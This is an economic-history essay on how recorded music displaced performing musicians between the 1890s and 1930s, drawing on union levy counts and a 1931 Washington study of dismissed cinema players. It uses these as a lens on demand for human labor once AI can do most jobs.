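# What Recorded Music Did to Performing Musicians, and What It Shows About Demand for Human Labor

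## Musicians' work before recordings, and the machines that changed it

Between the 1890s and the 1950s, a run of inventions let people hear music without paying anyone nearby to play it. Together, the player piano, the phonograph, radio, sound film and the jukebox could do most of the work that performing musicians (people who play or sing for pay, to an audience or for a recording) had lived on. Many players lost their jobs, but a century later bars, churches and concert halls still hire people to play. What happened to the players in the meantime, and can we learn anything from their experience about work once AI can do most of what people now do for a living?

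Economists have begun to cite musicians as a hopeful precedent. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, a February 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, Adam Ozimek gave the survival of live performance as a reason to expect lasting demand for human work.

### Earning a living around 1900

In *Labor and Administration*, the labor economist John R. Commons (1913) compared a musicians' union to a stock exchange. He described a union hall where band leaders hired players for theatres, parades and dances, and where a man might hire his colleagues one day and work for one of them the next. The New York hall had room for a thousand or more. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), whose local branches ran these halls, formed in 1896 and had 64,000 members in the United States and Canada by 1913. They included almost everyone who played an instrument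 for a living, except soloists and organists, so the union's records cover most of the trade.

More than half of those members also had another occupation. In a small town, perhaps only the bandleader made a living from music. The AFM required members with a second craft to join that craft's union too, if there was one, so many bandsmen must have paid dues to two unions.

Even in a big city, steady work was scarce. Of the 975 union members in St. Louis, about 150 had the best jobs, playing eight months in a theatre orchestra and four in a summer garden, usually for $1,000 or $1,100 a year. The other 800 or so lived from one engagement to the next. A player got $4 for a ball that ended by two in the morning and $1 for each hour after that, $5 for a church service, and $3 or $4 for a funeral that went as far as the cemetery. The union's price list also had rates for baseball games, saloon concerts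 and cornerstone layings. About fifty men had regular places in cafés, restaurants and hotels. In New York, some three hundred of the best players earned between $1,500 and $2,000 a year, while most members there made less than $1,000.

Touring companies added to the demand for local musicians. An opera or minstrel troupe might carry a full orchestra, but other shows traveled with three or four players, or only a leader who could play the piano, and hired the rest locally. Vaudeville, the variety theatre of the day, also employed musicians. Many players taught as well. Women played a much larger part in teaching, especially piano, than in performing on stage, according to *A New Sound of Music*, an H-Soz-Kult review of the historian James Kraft's book on the period.

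Historians disagree about how good a living musicians made before recordings. Kraft (1996), in *Stage to Studio*, treats the late nineteenth century as a golden age, when demand for skilled instrumentalists often exceeded supply. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the union, holds that before 1900 a competent player could rarely live by music alone. Much of the disagreement probably comes from which musicians each had in mind, since Kraft left out part-time players, who made up most of the union. This difference matters for judging the effects of later machines. A full-time violinist who lost his Saturday dances to a machine might have to change occupation, while a cigar maker who played the cornet on the side would lose a few dollars a week and would not be counted as unemployed.

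Cinemas, which depended on a machine, were the major new employer of musicians over the next two decades. Exhibitors first tried to show films without music, according to the union's journal, International Musician (1931), but people missed the glamour of the theatre, so cinemas began to hire musicians. In September 1926 a strike by 3,000 Chicago theatre musicians left 400 cinemas and vaudeville houses without music, according to *Musicians’ Strike* (1926), a cable report in New Zealand's Nelson Evening Mail. By 1928 about a quarter of all professional instrumentalists worked in silent cinemas, at wages well above those of other skilled workers, according to H-Soz-Kult, citing Kraft.

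### Player pianos, phonographs and Sousa's warning

In a player piano, air passes through holes in a moving paper roll and pushes down the matching keys. On early models, the owner only had to pump the pedals. EIG credits Edwin Votey with inventing it in 1895, though the musicologist Allison Wente, in Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*, places its origins in the 1880s. Makers sold it to families who owned a piano but could not play it well, so much of the playing it replaced was unpaid, done by a daughter or an aunt. *Queue the Roll* (Wente 2018) also places player pianos in theatres, saloons and roller rinks, where they could do the work of a hired pianist. Sales peaked in 1923. Concert pianists and piano teachers kept their work, and some pianists found new work recording the rolls.

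EIG notes that hotels still hire pianists while the player piano has almost vanished, and concludes that listeners prefer human pianists. This is only partly convincing, because the player piano also lost out to other machines. The phonograph and the radio replaced it in the parlor, and the jukebox replaced it in the saloon.

Thomas Edison built the phonograph in 1877. EIG dates the first commercial model to 1895, but the Columbia Phonograph Company was paying the US Marine Band to record in 1890. In the 1890s, most people who heard recordings did so on coin-operated machines in public places; home listening spread later. Although a phonograph could in principle replace a parlor singer or a small dance band, it did professional players little harm for twenty years or more. Brooks (1997), a historian of the record industry, writes in a review of Kraft's book that vaudeville and other live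 entertainment boomed until the rise of radio. Early phonographs were probably too quiet for a ballroom, since the sound came from a horn with no amplifier, and electrical recording began only in 1925.

John Philip Sousa, the march composer and leader of the country's best-known band, made the most famous protest against these machines in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906). He argued that families with a mechanical player would stop buying cheap instruments. Children who could hear music without working at it would grow "indifferent to practice", amateurs would die out, and teachers would lose their pupils. He feared for the village band, and for the country dance trio of violin, guitar and melodeon, whose pauses for rest had given the dancers time to talk. Some of his predictions were comic, such as a regiment marching to war behind a phonograph on a motor car. He expected that in the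 end "only the mechanical device and the professional executant" would remain, but twenty years later sound film hit full-time professionals hardest.

Sousa admitted that money was part of his objection. Composers earned nothing from rolls and records, and he was campaigning for a copyright bill that would change this. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and “The Menace of Mechanical Music”*, explains that amateurs mattered to him because they bought his sheet music, learned the marches at home and then bought tickets to hear his band play them. Opponents called him a hypocrite because the Sousa Band recorded prolifically. It made some 1,770 recordings in all, though Sousa conducted at only three of the sessions, none before 1906. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that piano rolls were parts of a machine, not copies of the music. Congress changed the law a year later to require royalties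 on rolls and records, as Scientific American recounts. Those royalties went to composers, while the musicians who had played on the records got only their session fees.

### Radio, sound film and the jukebox

Regular broadcasting in the United States began in 1920 with the results of the Harding–Cox presidential election. Sponsors arrived in 1922, and the national networks, NBC and CBS, formed in 1926 and 1927. At first musicians played on the air for free because they valued the publicity, and then the union's locals set pay scales, as Leiter describes. Radio created paid studio work, but it also let one orchestra reach every town within range of a transmitter, including towns where local musicians earned their money from people going out for the evening.

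Stations soon found that records could replace performers, and some led listeners to think a band was in the studio. The AFM complained to the federal radio regulator in 1930 and tried to have records labeled "for home use only." Pennsylvania's highest court sided with the musicians, but in 1940 a federal appeals court ruled that an orchestra leader's property rights in a performance ended when the record was sold. A station could then buy a record once and broadcast it as often as it liked without owing the players anything.

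Sound film removed the need for a pit orchestra or organist at each showing. Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* with a recorded orchestral score in August 1926, and *The Jazz Singer*, which added singing and some speech, in October 1927. (*Don Juan* came first, although EIG calls *The Jazz Singer* the first feature with synchronized recorded music.) Cinemas across the country let most of their players go within a few years. The jukebox spread in the 1930s, replacing the coin-operated player piano, and it could do the job of a bar pianist or a trio playing for dancers.

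Prohibition also changed musicians' work. The national ban on alcohol, in force from 1920 to 1933, closed many of the places that had employed musicians and all but ended the dances and picnics that societies used to hold in parks, according to the union's journal, International Musician (1930). Dance work moved into dance halls, hotels, restaurants and night clubs. More musicians got permanent jobs there, mostly younger ones who could play jazz, while older union members who had depended on the picnics did badly. Attributing the whole difference between musicians' work in 1915 and in 1930 to recordings therefore overstates the effect of the machines. The Depression, which began just as cinemas were installing sound, creates the same problem for the years after 1929.

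### What players lost and what listeners paid for

Displacement, the loss of jobs to a machine or recording that does the same work, is the easiest kind of harm to see, as when a cinema installs sound equipment and its violinist loses her job. Players could also keep their jobs but lose hours. In the early 1930s, theatres tried a government-backed plan to spread the work, under which each musician with a steady place gave it up every fourth week to someone unemployed, losing a quarter of his weeks. Pay could also fall while jobs and hours stayed the same. Before 1886, the five civilian bands in St. Louis had to match whatever price managers said they could get from a subsidized army band stationed nearby, so they earned less for the same parade. No machine was involved in that case, but a cheap recording can lower musicians' pay in the same way, and a count of employed players would not show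 it.

Whether recordings harm musicians depends on how listeners use them. Recorded music is a *substitute* for live playing if more of it lowers the demand for players, as when a café owner puts in a jukebox and stops hiring the pianist, and a *complement* if more of it raises that demand. In 1906 a San Francisco newspaper argued against Sousa that the talking machine would be a complement, because it would advertise his band and make people anxious to hear "the real thing". Both effects can happen at once to different musicians. A touring band can sell more tickets because a town has heard its records, while the local dance band draws a smaller audience.

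Listeners who pay for live music when a recording is nearly free must be getting something extra. Part of what they pay may be a *presence premium*, the additional amount buyers pay because the performer is there in person. In *The Enduring Appeal of Live Performance*, Skidelsky (2024) describes attending a 2018 hologram concert of Maria Callas, the soprano who died in 1977. It persuaded him that people go to concerts precisely because nobody has automated them. His presence premium would be the difference between what he would pay to hear Callas herself and what he would pay for the hologram, if the hall and the sound were the same.

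An earlier audience had a similar experience in Donaueschingen, Germany, in 1926, when a piano with no pianist played a recital of pieces too fast for human hands. *After the Music Box* (Michaud, 2019) quotes a reviewer who noticed an uneasy pause at the end, while people wondered whether to clap. They then clapped and called for an encore, which the piano played note for note. Neither story shows much about willingness to pay, since nobody offered those audiences the same music with a performer at a different price.

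The *human-origin premium* is the extra amount buyers pay because a human made something, with quality held equal. Suppose two recordings sound equally good, one by a person and one by software, and a listener will pay a dollar for the first and sixty cents for the second. The premium is forty cents, and it doesn't depend on presence, because neither performer is in the room. Both the human-origin premium and the premium for presence are easy to confuse with the value of a particular name. EIG gives the example of a painting that sold for $2 million as a Picasso and turned out to be a forgery, to the owner's dismay. A person painted the forgery too, but the buyer had paid for a work by Picasso in particular.

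Nearly all the recordings of this period let people hear music without the performer present, but somebody still had to play it first. The Marine Band's men earned a dollar an hour for recording in 1890, and by the time Commons wrote, New York's phonograph musicians earned $1.25. By 1929 James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago local and later the whole AFM, was arguing that musicians differed from other workers who lose out to machines because they made the very device that replaced them. A company that needed new records therefore still needed players, who could refuse to make them. A company whose software generates songs doesn't need players in the studio, although Suno, one of the firms now selling such software, has acknowledged in court that it trained its system on "tens of millions of recordings".

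## What economic theory predicts when a performance can be copied

Musicians can lose work even when customers still prefer live music, because customers usually don't do the hiring. In a bar, a hotel or a 1920s cinema, the owner hires the players and tries to recover their wages through fuller rooms and higher prices. The effect of recordings on musicians therefore depends on the owner's costs and revenue as well as the audience's taste.

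### A venue's choice

Suppose a venue owner can either hire a trio or play a recording. The venue's premium is the extra revenue the trio would bring in compared with the recording. It equals the part the owner can collect of what all the customers together would pay to have the players there. The cost gap is the extra cost of the trio. An owner who wants to make money hires the trio only if the premium is larger than the cost gap.

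Venues differ a great deal. A ballroom might lose half its dancers without a band, while a lunch counter might lose nobody. Write F(c) for the share of venues whose premium is c or less, so that 1 − F(c) is the share whose premium is above c. If a town has N venues, each would need h hours of musicians' work a week, and the cost gap is c, then

hours demanded = N × h × (1 − F(c)).

Imagine an invented town with 1,000 restaurants, where a trio would play ten hours a week in each, so h is 30 musician-hours. Musicians earn $20 an hour, so a trio costs $600 a week. Before recordings, the only alternative to a trio is silence. The extra revenue a trio brings in, compared with silence, is spread evenly across the restaurants from $0 to $2,000 a week. The 700 restaurants where it exceeds $600 hire trios, which gives musicians 21,000 hours of work a week.

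Then a machine becomes available for $60 a week. In every restaurant it brings in 70% of the extra revenue that a trio would. The trio's premium over the machine is the other 30%, which ranges from nothing to $600 depending on the restaurant. The trio costs $600, or $540 more than the machine, so only the tenth of restaurants with a premium above $540 still hire one. Hours fall from 21,000 to 3,000, a loss of 86%.

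People in this town still like live music. The average premium for it is $300 a week, or $1 a meal at a restaurant that serves 300 meals a week. Even if that premium never falls, a trio costs $1.80 a meal more than the machine. A visitor who looked only at the 100 restaurants that still have trios would find owners making money from live music, and might conclude that musicians had little to fear from machines. The town also has more music than before. About 257 restaurants that used to be silent now have a machine, so 957 of the 1,000 have music of some kind.

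The result depends heavily on pay. If the players accepted $18 an hour, the gap would shrink to $480 and 200 restaurants would hire them, double the number before. At $15 an hour, 350 restaurants would. A drop in demand can therefore lead to fewer hours, lower pay, or some of each. If a union keeps the hourly rate from falling, more of the drop becomes lost hours. Owners can also replace the trio with a single pianist, which lowers h by two thirds but leaves the number of restaurants with live music unchanged.

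The premiums are evenly spaced only for convenience. If most restaurants had premiums near $300 and a few wedding halls had premiums in the thousands, the machine would eliminate the restaurant work and leave the wedding work, even if wages then rose a good deal. For some goods, most premiums may be near zero. In the games experiment in *Creative destruction* (2026), labeling a product human-made did not raise what consumers would pay.

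In *B is for Baumol & Bowen*, the cultural economist Michael Rushton recalls that his ordinary Canadian high school held four or five dances a year with professional bands in the 1970s, and twice hired the rock group Heart before its first album. Disc jockeys soon replaced the bands because ticket money from teenagers could not pay for "a serious band with serious gear". The students may have liked the bands better. Rushton attributes the change to the rising cost of musicians, but records and loudspeakers also had to be good enough to dance to, and one school's dances can't separate the two causes.

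### Why live players grow dearer

In the mid-1960s, the Princeton economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why the cost gap tends to widen even if the machine never improves. They were studying why theatres, orchestras and opera companies kept running short of money. In their 1966 book, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, they point out that no one has managed to get a live performance of a 45-minute Schubert quartet much below three man-hours, since it always takes four players 45 minutes.

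*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) models an economy with two sectors. In one, say car manufacturing, output per hour of work rises at a steady rate r. In the other, which includes live music, it doesn't rise at all. Workers can move between the sectors, so wages in both rise at the rate r. Let W be the starting wage, a the number of concerts that an hour of work produces, and b the number of cars it produces at the start (both tiny fractions). After t years the labor cost of a concert is We^(rt)/a, which grows without limit. The labor cost of a car is still W/b, because the higher wage and the higher output cancel out. If r is 2% a year, the concert doubles in cost relative to the car in about 35 years.

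Economists call this the cost disease, which Rushton points out is an odd name for something that happens only because a society is getting richer.

Marginal Revolution's *The Baumol Effect* (2019) calculates the labor cost of performing Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14, which takes four players 40 minutes each, or 2.66 hours of work. At the 1826 average wage of $1.14 an hour, a performance cost $3.02. At the 2010 average of $26.44, it cost $70.33, or 23 times as much. These figures assume the players earned the average wage and leave out rehearsal, travel and the hall, so they show how the relative cost changed, not what any quartet charged.

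Recordings largely avoid this problem because the 2.66 hours of labor go into the first copy, and later copies need hardly any. With 10,000 buyers, the four players' time comes to about one second per buyer. Baumol noted in 1967 that the mass media had created "close substitutes for live performance" whose productivity had risen spectacularly. The price of a live quartet has therefore risen faster relative to a recording of the same piece than relative to most other things.

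Thirty-five years later in the invented town, wages and incomes have doubled, but the machine still costs $60 a week. A trio now costs $1,200, so the cost gap is $1,140. If diners' premiums have also doubled, the highest is $1,200, and premiums cover the gap at 50 restaurants instead of 100. The town still spends $60,000 a week on trios but gets half as many hours of live music.

Working hours in the wider economy depend on how people spend their money, and Baumol worked out two cases. In the first, people keep dividing their spending between live music and cars in the same proportion. Live music then keeps the same share of the workforce, musicians' hours don't change, and spending on live music rises with wages. Live music shrinks only relative to cars, because car output keeps growing. In the second case, people keep the *quantities* in proportion, so that twice as many cars go with twice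 as many concerts. Workers then have to keep moving into live music until almost everybody works there. A lasting preference for human work would have to look something like this second case to employ a growing share of people.

Baumol thought higher education was already going this way. He was gloomier about the theatre, and expected many other services to shrink to a luxury trade or be left to amateurs. Orchestras have done better than he and Bowen feared. Luksetich's *Orchestras* reviews one study that found deficits were temporary, because orchestras toured more and added ensemble and summer concerts, and another that found the gap between costs and earnings was shrinking at every orchestra in the sample. Donors and governments also helped to cover the gap, but a bar owner who hires a trio can't ask for tax-deductible gifts.

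### Rising incomes

The same growth that makes musicians more expensive to hire also makes their customers richer. Baumol (2006) gave this point some importance in *The Arts in the “New Economy”*. A society that produces more per hour in nearly every line of work can afford more of everything, including concerts, but it may not choose to buy more concerts. To find out whether it does, economists estimate the income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same.

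But the price of live music doesn't stay the same. Suppose a country spends $10 million a week on players at $20 an hour, which buys 500,000 hours. Then incomes double, and so does the players' pay, to $40 an hour. If spending on players also doubles, it still buys 500,000 hours. If spending rises by only 60%, to $16 million, it buys 400,000 hours, so musicians lose a fifth of their hours even though spending on live music has gone up.

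If players' pay keeps up with incomes, the growth rate of hours per person is roughly the growth rate of incomes multiplied by the difference between the income elasticity and the price elasticity (the percentage by which the quantity people buy falls when the price rises by 1%). With incomes growing at 2% a year and a price elasticity of 1, hours per person grow by 1% a year if the income elasticity is 1.5 and shrink by 0.4% a year if it is 0.8.

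*Empirical Studies of Demand for the Performing Arts* (Seaman, 2006) could confirm the common assumption that the live arts are a luxury good (one with an income elasticity above 1) only in the rare studies that allowed for the value of people's time. A concert takes time as well as money, and time is worth more to people with high wages, so the full price of going out rises with income even if the ticket price doesn't. Price elasticities are no more settled. Createquity's *Attendance and Public Participation in the Performing Arts* (2015) counts 29 studies of price or income effects, of which 12 found that buyers did not respond much to price and four found a strong response.

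Longer-run American figures don't look like those of a luxury good either. According to Baumol's reference entry *Performing Arts* (2018), Americans spent about 15 cents of every $100 of disposable income on admissions to artistic performances in 1929 and about 5 cents in 1982, with almost no change after the Second World War. If the share stays flat and costs rise about as fast as incomes, hours per person are flat too. Baumol nonetheless thought demand was fairly income-elastic. If he was right, something else must have held the share down, probably films, records and television.

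Broadway theatre shows a similar pattern. *The Demand for Broadway Theater Tickets* reports that attendance in an average week of February 1963 was only 20% higher than in 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, although real income per person had risen by 160%. The population had grown by about half, so attendance per person had fallen. Spending on the performing arts as a whole more than tripled over the same period.

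### New listeners, famous names and Rosen's superstars

Recordings can also increase the demand for live playing. Somebody who first hears jazz on the radio may go looking for a dance hall. In the model, this raises N, the number of venues for which live music is worth considering, or it raises the premiums. The invented town would need enough new listeners to support 600 new venues with trios to regain its 18,000 lost hours. According to RAND's *The Performing Arts*, audiences for live performance in the United States grew along with sales of recordings, but the market for recorded and broadcast performance grew much faster.

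Records also sell concert tickets, but mostly for the performers who made them. In 1981 the American economist Sherwin Rosen used two features of performance to explain why so much of the money might go to so few performers. Listeners consider a lesser singer a poor substitute for a better one, because two dull concerts don't make up for missing a good one. And a singer puts in about the same effort whether 200 people hear her or two million, if some technology can carry her voice that far. Even if each listener would pay only slightly more to hear the best singer than the next best, the difference adds up to a large sum across a huge audience. Employers who want that revenue bid up her pay.

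For example, suppose 100 towns each have a 200-seat hall and their own singer. Listeners would pay $10.50 to hear the best singer and $10 to hear any of the other 99, so by that measure she is 5% better. A full hall takes in $2,100 with her and $2,000 with an ordinary singer, so an owner will pay her at most $100 more than the others. If the ordinary fee is $500, she earns up to $600.

Now a broadcast can carry one singer to all 100 towns. Listeners would pay $5 to hear a broadcast by an ordinary singer and $5.25 to hear the best, so she is still only 5% better. But the extra quarter from each of 20,000 listeners adds up to $5,000. If several broadcasters compete for her, her fee rises to about $5,500, eleven times the ordinary fee. With a million listeners, the same singing would earn her about $250,500.

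Some listeners still want to hear a singer in person. Suppose 20 of the 100 halls keep enough of these listeners to continue hiring a local singer at $500. Then 79 singers lose their evening's work, and the total paid to singers drops from $50,100 to $15,500. The average fee among the 21 still working rises from $501 to $738, because one of them is the star.

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, gives a more general version. A theatre of size s that hires a performer of talent t earns revenue proportional to (s × t)^(1/φ), where a high φ means that serving a large audience is hard. A technology like television lowers φ. When φ is 1, a performer who is 5% more talented adds 5% to the theatre's revenue, and when φ is one half she adds about 10%. Koenig shows that when φ falls, more performers reach very high incomes, the gains are larger at higher income levels, mid-paid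 jobs decline, and some performers leave the trade. Koenig found this pattern when local television stations opened in the United States, though in an earlier draft top incomes rose only where stations had to compete for talent.

There were star musicians before there were recordings. *Superstars have always been with us* (ArtsJournal, 2015) quotes Paul Krugman on the soprano Jenny Lind, who toured America from 1850 to 1852 without a microphone. She made about $350,000 from 93 concerts. Relative to average incomes, that is about $2 million a concert today, roughly what Krugman reckoned Taylor Swift was making. This is good evidence against the idea that recording technology created superstars. It is weaker evidence against Rosen's theory, since one singer could already reach thousands of people in a large hall, and Lind's fees don't show what happened to less successful singers.

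Talent may also matter less than Rosen thought. In *Stardom and Talent*, Adler (2005) argues that fans enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can talk about it with others who know it. A singer who happens to be slightly better known at the start can therefore keep gaining fans and become a star with no more talent than the rest. In that case, the 79 singers in the example could lose their work to someone no better than they were.

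Mid-level performers have the most to lose. Baumol's example is vaudeville, where demand for second-tier acts disappeared because of star performances on the mass media. The Marx Brothers and W. C. Fields had learned their trade in that second tier. Similarly, RAND found that midsized nonprofit arts groups had the most difficulty covering their costs.

### Head count, hours, median pay and top pay

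The singers' example shows why no single number can describe what happened to musicians. Head count is how many people work as performers, hours are how much paid playing they do, median pay is the yearly earnings of the performer in the middle of the pay ranking, and top pay is what the best-paid few earn. These measures can move in different directions. If a thousand players each lose half their engagements, hours fall by half but the head count doesn't change. If the worst-paid half then leave the profession, the head count falls, and the median among those who remain may rise even though nobody's pay has risen.

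The table gives what each theory implies when recordings become cheap and good.

| | Head count | Hours | Median pay | Top pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venue choice | Falls, though by less than hours if players stay on part-time | Fall most where premiums are small | Falls, unless a union or better jobs elsewhere hold up the rate | Little change |
| Rosen's superstars | Falls | Fall outside the top ranks | Falls | Rises steeply, most of all at the very top |
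| Cost disease | Steady if spending keeps pace with pay | Steady on the same condition, otherwise they shrink | Rises with wages in other trades | Rises at about the same rate |

The theories disagree most clearly about median pay. Under the cost disease, it should keep up with other wages because players can leave for better-paid work. Baumol allowed that wages in one activity can lag for a while, and he made an exception for a trade that is disappearing completely. Musicians also have a reason to put up with low pay, since many of them love playing. A long lag in their hourly earnings, with no shortage of players, would be evidence against the cost disease in this trade. So would a fall in the cost of an evening of live music relative to an evening of recorded music.

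It would count against the venue model if ordinary cinemas, bars and restaurants got recorded music and still hired musicians for as many hours as before at the same rates. A fall in hours would not be enough to confirm the model, because a slump or a ban on alcohol would cut hours whether or not a venue had recorded music. The fall would also have to be larger or earlier where recorded music arrived first.

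Rosen's theory would be in doubt if audiences grew many times over and employers competed for the best performers, but top pay rose no faster than the median or mid-ranking players gained as much as the stars. The hope that richer customers will keep musicians employed depends on hours per person rising, or at least holding steady, as incomes rise. It fails if hours drop, even if ticket revenue climbs, so spending figures can't test it.

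## Cinema musicians in payroll counts and interviews, 1927-1931

Cinemas are a good test of the venue model because more than half of American picture houses installed the same kind of sound equipment within about three years, and the musicians' union recorded how many members worked in theatres before and after. In 1931 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published two studies of the result. The first, in August, used the union's records for the whole country. For the second, in November, an investigator examined the staffing of cinemas in Washington, DC, and then visited the homes of about fifty musicians who had lost their jobs there.

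### The national count

Theatre musicians had to pay 2% of their earnings into a defense fund that the AFM had set up to fight recorded music, so the fund's records also served as a count of them. According to the Bureau, 19,780 theatre musicians paid the levy in 1928–29, 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31. The number fell by 9,985, or just over half, in two years. The Bureau printed the decline as 9,885, and *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, repeats the error. The New York local had 3,200 members working in theatres in 1928 and 1,500 in 1931, a fall of 53%.

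Cinemas installed sound over the same period. The country had 140 sound projectors in August 1927. Sound equipment was in 1,300 theatres by January 1929 and in 13,128 of 21,993 by January 1931.

The starting figure of 19,780 needs a small correction. In his *President's Report to Boston Convention* (International Musician, 1930), the AFM's president, Joseph Weber, explained that it came from a survey by the union's treasurer, and that the levy began with 19,250 players. Starting from 19,250, the loss is 49% instead of 50%. The larger problem is that some players had already lost their jobs by then. *Music History* (2010), an article in the New York local's magazine, Allegro, puts the number in cinema pits at about 22,000 in 1926. According to *Labor Troubles*, a film historian's chapter on the unions of the period, as many as 2,600 theatre musicians were looking for work by the end of 1928.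 Measured from 1926, the loss is about 55%.

The levy also gives a rough idea of pay. Theatre musicians' total earnings fell from $960,623 a week in 1928–29 to $678,713 a year later, a drop of 29%, while the number of players fell by 28%. Average pay therefore hardly moved, from about $49.90 a week to $48.97. The venue model predicts that owners will cut jobs in this way where a union holds the rate steady. But the average may hide some pay cuts. If the small cinemas with the worst-paid pianists let their players go first, the average would have risen unless other players earned less. *Labor Troubles* reports that the union in St. Louis accepted a cut of thirteen dollars a week.

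The levy covered only theatre jobs, so a player who stopped paying it might have found work in a hotel. It also covered Canada, and playhouses as well as cinemas. The number of playhouses open to touring companies fell from about 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 ten years later, before sound film arrived. Some of the lost jobs must have been in playhouses that had been losing audiences to films for years.

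The levy figures exclude nonunion players. Weber thought the AFM had almost every professional band and orchestra player, but *Labor Troubles* says most small-town musicians belonged to no union. If so, the true loss was larger than 9,985, since small-town cinemas rarely had a stage show to keep a pianist employed.

Even so, the levy is much better evidence than the guesses people were making at the time, because a musician had no reason to pay 2% on wages he wasn't earning. The guesses came from people who had reasons to prefer their own numbers. In 1929 the organizers of a New York protest march claimed 35,000 musicians were out of work, while the AFM claimed 3,000. That autumn Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a trade paper for cinema owners, reported 5,000 jobs lost, and Weber told Time's *Music* that 10,000 musicians were out of work.

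### Why some theatres kept their players at first

The Bureau sorted cinemas into three kinds. At the grandest, such as the Roxy in New York, an orchestra of 50 to 75 gave a concert, then played for the variety acts, and rested while the film ran. Mixed houses, which showed a film and some vaudeville, had 7 to 40 players. Cinemas that showed only films were by far the most common, and had 1 to 7 players.

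In the first two kinds of theater, a film with its own music didn't save the owner much, because he still needed the orchestra for the live acts. The owner of a picture-only theater had employed musicians solely to accompany films, so he had no work for them once the films came with music. A talking film without music would still have needed a pianist, and the Bureau concluded that recorded music, more than recorded speech, had put the players out of work.

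The orchestras that survived depended on vaudeville, which was collapsing. The country had 907 vaudeville theatres in 1919, and by 1931 the Palace in New York was the only one still presenting top-class acts. Nearly all the others had become cinemas. When the Depression began to hurt cinemas, managers thought the film drew the crowd, so they cut the live acts, and the musicians and stagehands lost their jobs too.

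Nobody can divide the job losses neatly between sound film and the Depression, partly because the slump gave managers a reason to save money, but they could drop the orchestra only because sound films didn't need one. The Bureau wrote in August 1931 that the Depression had only recently begun to do serious damage to the film business. Theatres had already lost more than a quarter of their players in the single year 1929–30, so sound probably caused most of that early loss.

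### Washington, October 1930

The Bureau chose Washington for its closer study because it believed the slump had affected the city less than any other of its size, and because every cinema there had sound. The first cinema installed it in December 1927, and the last had done so by the middle of 1930. Some small cinemas could not afford the equipment and closed.

The musicians all lost their jobs at the same time, in October 1930, when the union local and the theatre owners signed a new agreement. Until then, many owners had been paying for both a sound system and musicians.

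The table gives the number of permanent musicians before and after that agreement. The cinemas were segregated, and the Bureau counted those for white and Black audiences separately.

| Cinemas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 3 large downtown houses with stage shows | 78 | 61 |
| 5 first-class downtown houses, films only | 58 | 8 |
| 5 smaller downtown houses | 5 | 0 |
| 11 first-class neighborhood houses | 15 | 1 |
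| 12 smaller neighborhood houses | 14 | 0 |
| **All white cinemas** | **170** | **70** |
| 5 larger Black cinemas | 17 | 2 |
| 7 smaller Black cinemas | 6 | 0 |
| **All cinemas** | **193** | **72** |

The white cinemas also let go of eight relief players, who had filled in on the regular musicians' days off, bringing their losses to 108 of 178 musicians, or 61%. The Black cinemas lost 21 of 23, or 91%. Two of the Black cinemas had opened with sound equipment and never hired musicians, so they don't add to any count of lost jobs.

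The comparison between cinemas within the city is the strongest evidence in either study. White cinemas that showed only films went from 92 permanent players to 9, a loss of 90%. The three houses with stage shows lost 22% in the winter season and 29% in the summer, when the agreement let them drop six more players. All these cinemas were in the same city and signed with the same union in the same month, so a general slump can't easily explain why the film-only cinemas lost a much larger share. The larger houses may have had more money to spend on an orchestra, but the first-class downtown cinemas had money too, and they kept only organists.

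Sound did remove between a fifth and a third of the musicians at Washington's stage-show houses, though. In August the Bureau had written that sound caused no change in the number of musicians at theatres like these.

### What became of the players

The Bureau then tried to find out what had happened to the dismissed musicians. This was difficult because the dismissals had led to further hiring and firing. Some cinemas fired more musicians than they needed to and filled the vacancies with players from other cinemas. Some hotel and restaurant orchestras dismissed their own musicians and hired cinema players instead. The Bureau and the union decided to track anyone who had worked in a cinema and had no cinema job after October 1930. This excluded hotel musicians who lost their jobs to cinema players, although they too were out of work because of the cinema dismissals.

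That produced a list of 101 white musicians. The Bureau didn't follow up the players from the Black cinemas. About a year later:

- 11 had full-time work in music, mostly in restaurants and hotels
- 19 had part-time work in music, such as teaching, radio or the Soldiers' Home Band
- 21 had taken up other occupations
- 22 had no job, 13 of them living on a relative's earnings and 9 with no support
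- 20 had left the city, some for jobs elsewhere and some to look for one
- 8 could not be found

Of the 73 musicians whose situation in Washington the Bureau knew, 15% were making a full-time living from music and 30% had no work. Their chances were poor because there were already too few jobs for the city's other musicians. The union local had 443 members in the city who considered music their main occupation, and only 210 of them had permanent or temporary playing jobs.

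Some of the musicians interviewed earned much less after changing occupation. An organist who had earned $62 a week became chief usher at the theatre for $10, plus $15 for doing its advertising. He and his wife gave up their apartment and moved in with her mother. He later became assistant manager of another theatre at $40, and didn't expect to play for a living again. A widow with two children at school had earned $42.50 as an organist. She took a job at a department store for $16, then one at a clothing store, where she averaged about $25.

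A few did better, including two men who had started on a second occupation before their cinema work ended. One, a pianist who had made about $40 a week in a small neighborhood cinema, had an advertising business on the side, and his wife reported that it had grown by more than half since he stopped playing. The other had been studying law while he worked in the pit, and began work as a lawyer within a week of his dismissal. He earned much less but thought his prospects were better.

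Older players with no other trade had the hardest time. One had played in the Petrograd opera orchestra when the bass Chaliapin sang there. After eleven years in a Washington cinema, he put $5,000 into a music store that was losing money. A pianist who had made about $40 a week at a small theatre was waiting for the result of a civil-service examination and sometimes did not know where the next day's food would come from.

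The investigator found only two or three families in such dire need among the fifty or so homes. Most of the musicians were getting by, but they disliked what they were doing and hoped to return to music. Among the 21 with other occupations, most of those the Bureau described were earning less than before. The Bureau looked only once, in 1931, when almost any American who lost a job had trouble replacing it, so it is hard to know how long the losses lasted.

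### Projectionists and radio players

Projectionists gained from the switch to sound. Before it, a licensed operator ran the projector with an assistant, often a boy, who earned about $15 a week in Washington. Sound projectors needed more skilled attention, and the union's agreements now required two licensed operators. In the city's white cinemas, 34 assistants became full operators, at basic weekly rates from about $40 in a small neighborhood house to $85 downtown. Operators who already had licenses got raises, from $65 to $85 in the first-class downtown houses but only from $40 to $42.75 in the smallest.

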